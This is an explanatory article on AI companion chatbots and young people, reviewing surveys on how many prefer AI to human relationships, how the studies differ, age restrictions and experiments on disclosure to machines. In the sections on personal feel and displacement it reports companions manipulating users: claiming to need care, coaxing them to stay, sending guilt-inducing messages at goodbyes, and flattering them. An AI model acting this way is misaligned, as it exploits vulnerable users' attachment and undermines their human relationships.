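# AI companions and young people's preference for them over human relationships

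## What is an AI companion, and what does it mean to prefer one to people?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for personal conversation, friendship, emotional support or romance. Most now run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write fluent replies on almost any subject. Adolescents took up AI companions quickly in the early 2020s. Some now report that talking to a companion is as good as talking to a friend, or better, and some have discussed a serious worry with one instead of a person. Psychologists still disagree about whether using companions eases loneliness, deepens it or merely occurs alongside it, but lawmakers have already begun to restrict their use.

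Researchers define AI companions differently. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, define them by what they offer, which is social companionship as a friend, mentor, relative or romantic partner. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, similarly reserves the term for systems that companies build for lasting emotional bonds. These definitions exclude a fifteen-year-old's use of ChatGPT to talk about her parents' divorce. A broader definition, based on how people use a system, would include it. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, gave American teenagers a definition of this kind, with ChatGPT and Claude among the possible companions.

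### Apps, assistants and a chatbot inside Snapchat

Character.AI and Replika are the best-known dedicated companion apps. According to *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, Character.AI users create characters, give each one an avatar and a voice, and talk with them by text, voice message or call. They can also publish characters for others to use, some of them in the likeness of fictional heroes or celebrities. Replika presents itself as a friend or partner, and users can project it into their own room through augmented reality. User counts vary depending on who is included. De Freitas reports 2.5 million users for Replika and 28 million active users for Character.AI, while *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) reports over 30 million registered users for Replika.

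General chatbots have many more young users. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 American survey by Faverio and Sidoti in which 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT, 23% Google's Gemini and 20% Meta AI. Most of that use has nothing to do with friendship, but it can lead to a relationship. Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners and found that many of the relationships had begun by accident, while the person was using the chatbot for something else. They did not know the posters' ages, and because they could collect only the most popular posts, the romances in their sample are probably more dramatic than usual.

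Snapchat's My AI is a chatbot in the same app where teenagers message their close friends. It was introduced in February 2023 and opened to all users that April. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) reports that about 70% of 303 Belgian adolescents surveyed in August and September of that year had sent it something. The survey question asked only whether they had ever done so, so the figure doesn't distinguish those who tried it once from regular users.

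### What makes a session feel personal

The user opens the app, types or says whatever is on their mind, and gets a reply within seconds, often with a question that invites another message. De Freitas describes an interview study of 14 people who talked with Replika every day, for anywhere from a few minutes to hours. Some kept the app open while they worked, and others used it at a set time, such as at lunch or just before bed.

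Much of a companion's personal feel comes from text that does not appear in the chat. Before the conversation starts, the app typically gives the model a written description of the character, including a name, a temperament, a history and perhaps a relationship to the user. The model then writes replies that fit this persona. Users can often write or adjust the description themselves, and on an app called Kindroid they can create a whole circle of characters. A language model does not by itself carry anything over from one conversation to the next, so the app saves earlier messages, or notes on them, and adds these to what the model reads before it answers. A reply on Wednesday can then include a question about Tuesday's exam.

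A relational style is a way of speaking as if the chatbot had feelings and a bond with the user. If a user describes a bad day, a plain chatbot might offer suggestions, while a relational one might add "I am here for you" or write that it had been waiting to hear from them. Because only the wording differs, an experimenter can change the style while keeping the advice the same. Some products go further. Companions on the app Nika AI write a journal entry after a conversation passes fifty exchanges, describing their "feelings" about it. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 emerging adults (people aged about 18 to 25) who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a companion, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. The chatbots claimed to need the user's care, coaxed users into staying and pushed for a more intense relationship. The sample was small, and most of the volunteers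 had posted about their relationships or belonged to online communities, so the study shows that such messages occur but not how often.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) is the closest look at how these features work together for teenagers. It draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. The title names the three ingredients: replies that fit what the user has just said, a history that both sides can refer to, and a recognisable character who seems to be someone. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not protect posters from guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it. When a companion forgot things, or a company changed the model, some saw it as damage to the relationship rather than a technical fault. Nobody verified the posters' ages,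 and the researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the collection is a poor guide to ordinary teenage users.

To explain the appeal of AI companions, De Freitas compares them with people, pets, celebrities and objects on seven features. Only companions have all seven, at least in part. People can respond, empathise and validate, but they are not always available and they do judge. Pets are available and do not judge, but they cannot discuss an exam. The classification is his own and is not based on measurements, and the feature he calls sentience is whether users perceive an inner life. The comparison still explains why someone might rank a companion above people on one feature and below them on another.

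### Four things that "preferring AI" can mean

Headlines about young people who prefer AI to humans rest on several different measures. Robb and Mann's questionnaire covers three of them.

| Measure | What the young person reports | Robb and Mann's question |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | AI conversation is more satisfying than conversation with friends | How the two compare, from "much less" to "much more" satisfying |
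| Serious matters | Taking something important to an AI instead of a person | Whether this has ever happened, and how often |
| Time | Spending more time with AI than with friends | How the two compare, counting friends online and in person |
| Stated preference | Saying outright that one prefers AI | No such question |

Leila, an invented example, is sixteen, sees her friends every day and messages them all evening. One night she worries about how little she has been eating. Her best friend cannot keep a secret and her mother would panic, so she talks it over with ChatGPT for forty minutes. In a survey, Leila would have to say that she has chosen an AI over a person for something serious. She would also say that she finds these conversations less satisfying than those with her friends, spends far more time with her friends, and prefers people. She therefore meets only one of the four measures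 of preference, and she chose ChatGPT that night mostly for discretion.

Time spent with a companion can be a misleading measure of preference because it also depends on how many friends are within reach. A boy who has just moved to a new town may spend more hours with a Character.AI character than with friends, even though he would rather be with friends. Satisfaction depends on the friends too. Someone with good friends who finds a companion "about the same" is rating it more highly than someone without good friends who gives the same answer. Reports that combine "as satisfying" with "more satisfying" into one figure include people who expressed no preference. Robb and Mann also asked their whole sample about satisfaction, including teenagers who had never used a companion, but asked only users about time and serious matters, so the percentages describe different groups.

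How close users feel to an AI depends heavily on the product. De Freitas reports that Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users, answering similar questions, ranked it below every human relationship. Both results come from people who already used the product, so they cannot show how close a typical teenager would feel.

### Loneliness, isolation and social anxiety

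Loneliness is the painful feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Social isolation is having few contacts, which an outsider could in principle count. A student in a crowded hall of residence can be lonely, while someone with only two friends may not be if they don't want more. Researchers therefore measure loneliness by asking people about the feeling, for example how often they feel left out. A chatbot might ease loneliness without adding any human contact, so a study would have to measure both loneliness and isolation to detect this.

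People with social anxiety persistently fear and avoid situations in which others may judge them, such as speaking in class, joining a table at lunch or phoning a stranger. Their central worry is that others will think badly of them, which is called fear of negative evaluation. Social anxiety becomes a disorder when it is severe and lasting enough to disrupt a person's life, but milder forms are common in adolescence. Socially anxious people often want company but avoid it, which can make them lonely. A confident teenager can also be lonely, for example after a best friend moves away, and an anxious teenager with one loyal friend may not be.

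### Four explanations of the link

There are several competing hypotheses about why distress and AI use might go together. The social compensation hypothesis is that people turn to technology to make up for poor offline relationships, so loneliness comes first. De Freitas explains this by saying that people become attached more readily to objects and other unusual targets when those close to them prove unreliable. This explanation comes from attachment theory, the branch of psychology that deals with how people seek comfort and safety from those they rely on.

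In displacement, AI use comes first, and friendships weaken because time and feeling that go to the AI no longer go to people. The usual explanation is that chatting satisfies the desire for company, or that users come to avoid people because they are unpredictable. De Freitas proposes that users' care for the companion can also displace friendships. When its messages express distress at a goodbye (he quotes one that reads "I exist solely for you, remember?"), users may feel responsible for it and give it the concern they would otherwise have given a friend.

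A more hopeful possibility is rehearsal, in which AI serves as practice for human contact. A shy boy might try out an apology on a chatbot before making it to his friend. If companions work this way, users should have more human contact after a period of use. It is doubtful, however, that this practice carries over to people, since many chatbots tend to agree with and flatter the user (sycophancy) and so offer little practice with people who interrupt, object or lose interest.

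Perhaps neither unhappiness nor chatbot use causes the other. Depression, bullying or a change of school could make a teenager unhappy and also leave them with long evenings to fill with a chatbot. In that case, taking the chatbot away would not relieve the unhappiness.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. A girl might start using a companion because she is lonely, gain some confidence from the practice, and a year later turn down invitations to stay in and chat with it.

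### What each kind of study can show

Most of the evidence on young people is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measure everyone once. Vanhoffelen and colleagues found that younger adolescents were more likely than older ones to have used My AI. Using a chatbot cannot change someone's age, but a single survey still cannot show whether teenagers lose interest as they grow up or whether those born later were more interested from the start. If a survey linked chatbot use to loneliness instead, either could influence the other, or a common cause could explain both.

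A longitudinal study measures the same people several times, so it can show what changed first. Suppose that two girls use AI equally in January and the lonelier one uses it more by June. That pattern supports compensation. If two equally lonely girls differ in January only in how much they use AI, and the heavier user is lonelier by June, that supports displacement. Either pattern could still have a common cause, such as a depression that began in the autumn and affected loneliness and AI use at different speeds. Yearly questionnaires will also miss anything that happens and fades within weeks.

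Only a randomised experiment, which assigns people to conditions by chance, avoids the problem of a common cause. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even on things nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. The result applies only to the conditions they compared. De Freitas points out that the two strongest studies of whether AI replaces human contact, a four-week randomised experiment and a 12-month panel, both lacked a group without AI. Such studies can compare kinds or amounts of use, but they cannot show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. Researchers also cannot ethically assign a thirteen-year-old to six months of AI romance, which is one reason participants in experiments are so often adults or university students.

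### Who may still use one

Age limits have changed quickly. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 (Nolan, 2025). The buyer that won the bankrupt company's auction in December 2026 will not receive minors' accounts, according to the company's notice *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). OpenAI released a separate ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, which ABC11 describes as having additional safety protections (*OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, a New York law will bar companion chatbots from flattering under-18s or suggesting to them that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the user (Levy, 2026). Providers will also have to verify users' ages (LaCasse, 2026).

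These limits affect who can be studied. Robb and Mann surveyed teenagers in April and May 2025, when Character.AI still accepted users aged 13 and over. A repeat of the survey in 2027 will include teenagers whose chatbots behave differently from those of 2025, and others who got past the age check with a false birthday and may not admit it.

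## How many young people prefer AI companions to people?

About one American teenager in ten finds conversation with an AI companion more satisfying than conversation with friends. About one in four has discussed a serious matter with an AI instead of a person, and about one in twenty-five spends more time with AI than with friends. All three estimates come from Robb and Mann's survey report for Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews children's media and campaigns for children. Researchers have since asked different questions of young people in more countries, and of adults. The share of users who favour AI in some way ranges from about a tenth to about half, depending on the wording of the question.

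### The Common Sense Media survey

NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17, a sample meant to represent the whole country. Respondents first read a broad definition of AI companions, which excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. By that definition, 72% had used a companion at least once. About 13% of respondents used one daily, 21% a few times a week, 18% a few times a month and 20% less often.

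Only the 758 teenagers who had used an AI companion answered the questions about time and serious matters, so the table's last column shows each answer as a share of the whole sample.

| What the teenager reported | Who answered | Share of those who answered | Share of all 1,060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation is more satisfying than conversation with friends | Everyone | 10% | 10% |
| The two are about the same | Everyone | 21% | 21% |
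| AI conversation is less satisfying | Everyone | 67% | 67% |
| Has chosen AI over a person for something important or serious | Users | 33% | about 24% |
| Has done so frequently | Users | 4% | about 3% |
| Spends more time with AI than with friends | Users | 6% | about 4% |

A third of the 758 users is about 250 people, or 24% of the full sample of 1,060. Teenagers who have never used a companion count as noes because they cannot have chosen one over a person. Similarly, 6% of users is about 45 people, or 4% of the sample.

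In the survey behind Common Sense Media's press release *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), 10% of teenagers found AI conversations more satisfying than those with friends. With 1,060 respondents, chance alone could move that result by about two points in either direction. The press release's figure of about one in three teenagers finding AI conversations "as satisfying or more satisfying" is accurate, but it adds two rows of the table together, and two-thirds of this group answered "about the same". A headline saying that a third of teenagers prefer AI therefore overstates the result threefold.

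The satisfaction figures also include guesses by the 28% who had never used a companion. If most of them guessed that a chatbot would be less satisfying, which seems likely, the figures understate how much actual users enjoy these conversations. If all of the roughly 106 teenagers who answered "more satisfying" were users, they would make up 14% of users, which is the highest possible share. By the same calculation, at most about 43% of users find AI as good or better.

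The figure on serious matters needs care for other reasons. Half of the users who had ever chosen an AI over a person had done so only once or twice. Only 24% of users said they had ever shared personal or private information with a companion, and the question gave secrets as an example. So at least 9% of users reported discussing something serious with an AI but never telling it anything private. Some may have asked only in general terms, and others may not have thought of their worries as information.

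The results are most lopsided for time spent. About 80% of users said they spent more time with friends than with AI, and most of those spent much more. Another 6% said they spent more time with AI, including the 1% of users, or about eight teenagers, who chose "much more".

Half of all the teenagers in the sample distrusted information and advice from AI companions, while 23% trusted it quite a bit or completely. Among users, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, though for most of them this had happened only once or twice.

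The survey does not show that most teenagers are replacing people with AI companions, and Robb and Mann write that most approach companions pragmatically and not as substitutes for people. In the press release, however, Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, described "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines", and Fox News repeated the line. Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions and supports legislation to ban them for minors. It bases this position largely on its own tests of the products, in which companions produced sexual material and dangerous advice, and those results would matter even if no teenager preferred AI to friends.

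### Easier, or better?

Far more young people describe interacting with AI as easier than describe it as better. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran the survey in November and December 2025 and included only teenagers who had already used a chatbot. Respondents said whether they agreed that interacting with a chatbot they used was easier or more comfortable than interacting with a real person. Among American teenagers who used chatbots every day, 65% agreed, compared with 36% of those who used them less often. In Brazil the figures were 66% and 44%, and in France 52% and 36%.

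Given how many American respondents were daily users, these answers suggest that roughly half of the teenage chatbot users in that sample find AI easier to talk to than people. In Robb and Mann's survey, at most about 14% of users found it more satisfying. The two surveys had different samples, but the difference in wording probably explains much of the gap. A boy may find it easier to tell a chatbot than his father that he has failed an exam, and still get more from his father's answer.

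Bickham and colleagues also found that 38% of American, 48% of Brazilian and 21% of French teenagers agreed that chatbots "can serve as a friend". This is an opinion about what is possible, and when Robb and Mann asked teenagers how they actually used or viewed AI companions, only 9% chose "as a friend or best friend".

In each of the three countries, at least half of the teenagers who asked a chatbot for advice also asked a parent, another caregiver or a friend about the same subject. Robb and Mann asked about serious matters that teenagers discussed with AI "instead of" a person, so their question would have left out many of these conversations.

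Daily users reported feeling much closer to their chatbots than others did. Among Americans, 49% of daily users agreed that they had developed a close relationship with their chatbot, compared with 17% of the rest, and 46% thought of it as a real person, compared with 18%. Feeling close to a chatbot may lead people to use it daily, or daily use may make them feel closer to it.

### Who says outright that they prefer AI

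Robb and Mann did not ask respondents whether they preferred AI companions to people, so the closest evidence concerns adults. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center and the polling firm YouGov. It found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven social or personal purposes, such as discussing their feelings, seeking company when lonely or amusing themselves. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share was 36%.

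When asked whether they would generally rather talk with AI or with friends or family, 11% of these users chose AI, 59% chose friends or family, and 27% valued both similarly. The 11% are about 3% of all adults online. If users under 30 answered as older users did, about 4% of people aged 18 to 29 would prefer AI, but younger users may well differ. Adding the users who valued both similarly, as headlines did with the teenage survey, would turn 11% into 38%.

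The centre's 11% is close to the upper limit of 14% for teenage users in Robb and Mann's survey, although the questions and ages differed. Both results suggest that only a minority clearly prefer AI to people, even among those who use it for company or conversation.

Many more of the adults favoured AI in limited ways. Of these adults, 39% agreed that AI understood them better than most people do, and 39% had told it things they would not tell other people. One in five said their AI was sometimes more reliable than friends or family. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

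Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on a survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. That is at least one respondent in six. But because the comparison is with only some friends or relatives, the answer doesn't show a general preference for AI over people. Many sociable people have a relative they would find harder to confide in than a chatbot.

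### Companion use in sixteen countries

The largest study so far measures how many young people use AI for company, which doesn't necessarily mean they prefer it to people. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab published it on 17 November 2026. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% to ask for advice and 33% as a companion.

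Few of these young people seem to have lacked human friends. Across the countries, a median of 93% had a close friend they saw in person, and 37% had a close friend they knew only online. Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. The researchers could not establish whether AI was adding to these human relationships or replacing them.

The researchers also asked AI companion users to rate the quality of the relationship. Almost half rated it high in Australia, but only 12% did in Poland, and medium was the most common rating in most countries. Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the study, reports that 41% rated their in-person friendship high for support and closeness. The Australian share is similar or higher, but the researchers warned against comparing the two directly because people may expect different things from a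 chatbot and a friend.

Countries also differed in how often young people used AI for any purpose. Gault puts daily use at about 20% in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, about 35% in Japan and Italy, and almost 40% in Brazil. Bickham and colleagues found a similar pattern among younger teenagers, with Brazilians using chatbots most often and the French least. They link this to attitudes in the wider society, citing international figures showing that close to 60% of Brazilian adults actively use AI, compared with slightly over 20% of French adults. Adults' enthusiasm for AI may therefore explain part of why teenagers in some countries are more open to an AI friend than those in others, and loneliness or poor friendships need not be the cause.

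Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness than those who did not, but it said its data could not show what caused the difference.

Accounts of the study also include two loneliness figures, 42% and 20%. These compare people with very high and low "digital attachment", though they are easy to mistake for the rates among companion users and others. Gallup based the digital attachment score on time spent on a favourite platform, going online in bed at night and feeling lost without a phone.

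Other parts of young people's lives were more strongly linked to wellbeing. Those who reported comfortable household finances, a safe home and a strong bond with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than those who reported the opposite.

### AI romance

Romantic use is less common than friendly use among teenagers, at least on the available measures. In Robb and Mann's survey, 8% of all teenagers surveyed, or about 85 people, had used an AI companion for romantic or flirtatious interactions. That figure would include anyone who had flirted with a character once as a joke.

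In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 9% of adult users had used a chatbot for romantic chat in the previous six months, which is between 2% and 3% of all American adults online. If the same 9% applies to the larger share of under-30s who use AI socially, the figure for that age group is about 3%. This is a rough guess, and probably too low if romance with chatbots appeals mainly to the young. Neither survey counted people who regarded an AI as their partner over months or years, as did many of the Reddit posters whom Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied.

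A much higher figure, 19%, comes from a survey of American high school students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. It is the share of students who said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI, though some reports present it as the share who had had one themselves. Several students could have answered "yes" because of the same relationship.

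This effect could be large. If only 1% of students had had an AI romance, these students were spread evenly among friendship groups, and each student knew about the love lives of 20 others, about 19% of students could truthfully answer "yes". The chance that neither a student nor any of the 20 had had one would be 0.99²¹, or about 81%. Few teenagers know that much about 20 classmates, and few would tell all of them about an AI romance, so the true rate is probably well above 1%, but answers to this question can't show how far above.

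### Why the estimates differ

Studies in this area often report a proportion of about one third, but the answers they count are very different, so they agree less than they seem to.

| Source | Who answered | What about a third of them reported |
|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | All American teenagers surveyed, aged 13 to 17 | Using AI companions for social interaction or relationships (33%) |
| Robb and Mann | The same teenagers | Finding AI conversation as satisfying as talk with friends, or more so (31%) |
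| Robb and Mann | Companion users only | Ever choosing AI over a person for a serious matter (33%) |
| Gault, on the Gallup study | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion (33%) |
| Bickham and colleagues | Brazilian chatbot users aged 13 to 17 | Frequently using chatbots to socialise (34%) |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | American adults online, aged 18 to 29 | Using AI for at least one social or personal purpose (36%) |

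Much of the confusion comes from differing definitions. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's definition of companion use included using AI for entertainment, which two-thirds of its companion users had done. Only 20% of those companion users, or about 5% of adults online, had turned to AI when feeling lonely. A newspaper could accurately report from the same survey that a quarter of American adults use AI companions or that one in twenty seeks comfort from AI when lonely.

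The 72% in Robb and Mann's survey probably also includes much casual use. It would be odd if more teenagers had used an AI as a companion than had used ChatGPT for anything, which was 59% in the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey. Use of other chatbots and differences between the samples could explain some of the gap, but some of Robb and Mann's respondents likely counted ordinary questions to a chatbot despite the survey's definition. Of their sample, 46% saw companions as a tool or program, and only 33% reported any social use.

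These surveys would classify Leila, the invented sixteen-year-old who took one worry to ChatGPT, in different ways. Robb and Mann would count her as a companion user who had chosen AI over a person. Gallup would count her among those who had asked AI for advice, but perhaps not among those who used it for company. Bickham and colleagues would include her in their sample, but not in the 30% or so of Americans who frequently socialise with chatbots. If she were eighteen, the Imagining the Digital Future Center would count her as an AI companion user because of a single conversation.

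Results also depend on who is surveyed. Bickham and colleagues excluded teenagers who had never used a chatbot, and 36% of their American respondents used one daily. Gallup, which did not limit its sample to users, found that about 20% of slightly older Americans used AI daily. Shares based on users are always larger than shares based on all young people, and the gap widens where fewer people use the technology.

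Question wording also affects the results. Asking whether people have "ever" done something counts those who did it only once, while asking whether they do it "frequently" leaves them out. People also tend to agree with survey statements, which may have raised some of Bickham and colleagues' results, such as the 49% of American daily users who agreed that they had a close relationship with their chatbot. Robb and Mann's satisfaction question did not push respondents in either direction, because it offered answers on both sides of "about the same".

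Finally, the samples differ in quality. NORC's sample was meant to represent American teenagers. Gallup chose people at random in only two of its 16 countries, where it interviewed them face to face. In the other 14, it used online samples that were not random. People in those samples may spend more time online than their peers and be more familiar with AI, so the 33% could be too high. Differences between two countries could also come partly from how Gallup found people in each. On embarrassing questions, face-to-face interviews could produce figures that are too low, since a teenager may not want to tell an interviewer about a chatbot girlfriend.

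### Girls and boys, younger and older teenagers

Girls are slightly more likely than boys to have tried an AI companion, but boys seem more open to a relationship with one. In Robb and Mann's survey, 31% of boys and 25% of girls had never used a companion. Among American chatbot users, Bickham and colleagues found that 42% of boys and 30% of girls used chatbots daily. The gap was wider for social uses, with 39% of boys and 24% of girls frequently using chatbots to socialise, and 40% of boys and 23% of girls using them to role-play. Boys were also more likely to agree that a chatbot can serve as a friend (46% against 33%).

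These findings are compatible, since more girls may try a companion while the boys who do so use it more often. But because Bickham and colleagues surveyed only users, they cannot show whether boys in general are more likely than girls to have a close tie with a chatbot. Part of the difference may also come from enthusiasm for AI in general. In a Pew survey they cite, boys were more likely than girls to expect AI to have a positive effect on them. Nearly all the statistically significant sex differences in Bickham and colleagues' survey came from the United States, so something common to all boys is unlikely to explain them.

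The evidence on age is thinner. In Robb and Mann's survey, 27% of teenagers aged 13 and 14 trusted a companion's advice, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Vanhoffelen and colleagues found an age difference in the same direction in the use of My AI. But trusting or trying a chatbot is not the same as preferring it to friends, and younger teenagers may also trust search engines more than older ones do.

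Social use of AI is about as common among adults aged 30 to 49 as among those aged 18 to 29. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 38% of the older group and 36% of the younger group used AI socially, compared with 17% of people aged 50 to 64. The appeal of AI conversation therefore seems to extend beyond young people to at least the younger half of their parents' generation.

### Is the preference growing?

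These surveys cannot show a trend because none of them repeated the same question about preference with comparable samples in different years. Robb and Mann's 10% was measured in a single spring. Comparing it with a later survey about "comfort" or "companionship" would confuse the effect of a different question with a change in young people.

The closest thing to a trend is in teenagers' unease about chatbots. Bickham and colleagues found that 29% of American teenagers surveyed in late 2025 considered chatbots creepy or were freaked out by them, compared with 35% in their laboratory's 2024 report and 44% in a 2025 survey by another organisation. They conclude that discomfort is fading. But in order of publication, the figures rise from 35% to 44% and then fall to 29%. Either opinion shifted back and forth within about two years or, more plausibly, the surveys differed in whom they asked and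 how. The latest survey included only teenagers who already use chatbots, and these teenagers are less likely to find them creepy.

In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of adults, 34% of users had been using AI in this way for less than a year. This may mean that the practice is spreading, but it could also mean that people take it up and drop it quickly, since a survey of current users cannot count those who tried it and stopped.

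## Why does it matter to young people that an AI does not judge them?

Freedom from judgment matters a great deal to some young people, but most teenagers who use AI companions do not give it as a reason. In the Common Sense Media survey, Robb and Mann asked the 758 users for their reasons and let them choose up to three.

| Reason | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Entertainment | 30% |
| Curiosity about the technology | 28% |
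| Advice | 18% |
| Always available to talk | 17% |
| Companions don't judge | 14% |
| Can say things they wouldn't tell friends or family | 12% |
| Easier than talking to real people | 9% |
| Practising social skills | 7% |
| Feeling less lonely | 6% |

About 106 teenagers, 14% of users and a tenth of the whole sample, chose "they don't judge me." Two other answers describe a similar relief: being able to say things they would hide from friends or family, and finding AI easier than people. Users could choose up to three answers, so between 14% and 35% chose at least one of these three. The limit probably didn't lower that share much, because the average user chose only about one and a half answers.

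However, the question covered all use of companions, and a user's reason for one serious conversation may be different. A boy who role-plays with a pirate character five nights a week, and once tells it that he has been shoplifting, would probably answer "entertainment". A third of users had taken something serious to an AI instead of a person. Even if everyone who chose "they don't judge me" were in that third, they would make up only about 42% of it. Many of the rest must have had other reasons, such as the late hour, or not thought of judgment when they filled in the form.

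### How the absence of a judge can lead people to say more

Leila, the invented sixteen-year-old from earlier, worries about how little she has been eating. If she tells her best friend, she will see that friend at lunch on Monday, and the friend may watch her plate and think of her differently from then on. The friend may also tell someone else, and Leila cannot take back what she said. While she is talking, Leila has to watch her friend's face, and at the first sign of alarm she may laugh it off and leave out the worst part.

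A student who confides in ChatGPT doesn't risk her reputation at school, because it doesn't know her classmates and can't gossip with them. She also sees no facial reaction as she writes, so she can finish her sentence, reread it and send it. This makes her more likely to start, and to include details she would have left out with a person. The advice she gets can then take those details into account.

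Psychologists studied the effect of not feeling judged long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues distinguish the physical presence of another person from the belief that someone is judging the answers as they are given. They describe a survey method in which the interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes down the answer and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, although they know that someone will eventually read what they wrote. They also cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, which found that people disclose more on computer forms than by traditional methods, especially about anything illegal or stigmatised.

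### Experiments on disclosure

In 2014, Gratch and colleagues at the University of Southern California published the first experimental test with a "virtual human". They recruited 239 adults aged 18 to 65 through Craigslist. Each had a spoken interview with Ellie, an animated woman on a screen, who began with small talk and moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled Ellie and others that a person in the next room was watching and controlling her. Regardless of what participants were told, a hidden operator controlled her in some interviews and software did in the rest.

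Participants who believed that the virtual human Ellie was automated reported less fear of negative evaluation than those who believed a person controlled her (16.5 points versus 18.6), and they made less effort to present themselves well. Whether a computer or a person actually controlled her made no detectable difference to either measure. Abrams (2014) reports in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* that participants who thought only a computer was listening also showed more intense sadness on video. One participant who knew people were watching complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

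The effect on fear was modest. Gratch and colleagues report 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. They also excluded more than a third of the participants, including those who did not believe what they were told about who ran Ellie, which weakens the assurance from random assignment that the groups were comparable. The experiment compared being watched by a stranger with being unwatched, whereas teenagers choose between confiding in an AI and confiding in a friend.

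The machine's form may matter too. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a short review of research on conversational software, cites an experiment in which people disclosed shame more readily to a disembodied voice than to an animated character or a human interviewer. The avatars that many companion apps offer could therefore bring back some of the discomfort of being looked at. But the review also cites several studies in which people told a chatbot more after it had disclosed something about "itself", as companions with a relational style often do.

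Two experiments are less favourable to the idea that people open up to machines. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied 492 German university students aged 18 to 35. Each student spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner, whose answers had been written in advance by either a language model or another student. When students thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people after the more personal questions. Students told that their partner was an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close, though they still felt some closeness.

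Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 adults (average age 44) to imagine a mental health consultation with either a doctor face to face, a doctor online or a chatbot. The consultation ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Participants felt no less inhibited with the chatbot, and they were less willing to disclose to it (an average score of 3.9) than to a doctor in the room (4.8). The online doctor's score of 4.2 did not differ significantly from the chatbot's, but that comparison is hard to interpret because most people in the online-doctor group seem to have suspected that they were reading a machine's messages.

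These results can be reconciled. Removing a judge makes it easier to speak, but people also speak in the hope of getting something, and many adults expect more from a doctor than from a chatbot. The balance will differ between a 44-year-old who trusts her doctor and a 16-year-old whose secret could spread through school within days. Experiments that assign listeners at random also measure the average response, while outside the laboratory the people who choose a chatbot are probably those who fear judgment most. The two 2026 experiments did not include a live conversation with a language model, and neither they nor the 2014 experiment included anyone under 18.

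### A friend's reproach and a nurse's attitude

In *Self-Care from Anywhere*, Bokolo, Govathson and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 women and girls aged 16 to 24 in Gauteng province, South Africa, to try an AI companion on WhatsApp that gives advice on HIV, sexual health and relationships. Most of the 20 who then joined focus groups preferred the AI to talking with a person because they found it empathetic and free of stigma. One said a friend would ask "how could you do that", while the AI would give her advice and options or refer her to someone. Another contrasted it with nurses who had treated her badly once she began to explain her situation.

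Not all of the participants were convinced. One said that she did not trust AI because it had no real feelings. Another asked what would happen if she tested positive and wanted to kill herself, when a doctor could offer counselling. All of the participants tried the companion while a member of the study team watched, and several of the researchers work for Audere, the organisation that built it, so participants may have been polite about it. Politeness is less likely to explain their complaints about friends and nurses, which suggest that the preference depends partly on how people have treated them. They might have been less drawn to the WhatsApp companion if the nurses at their clinics had been kinder.

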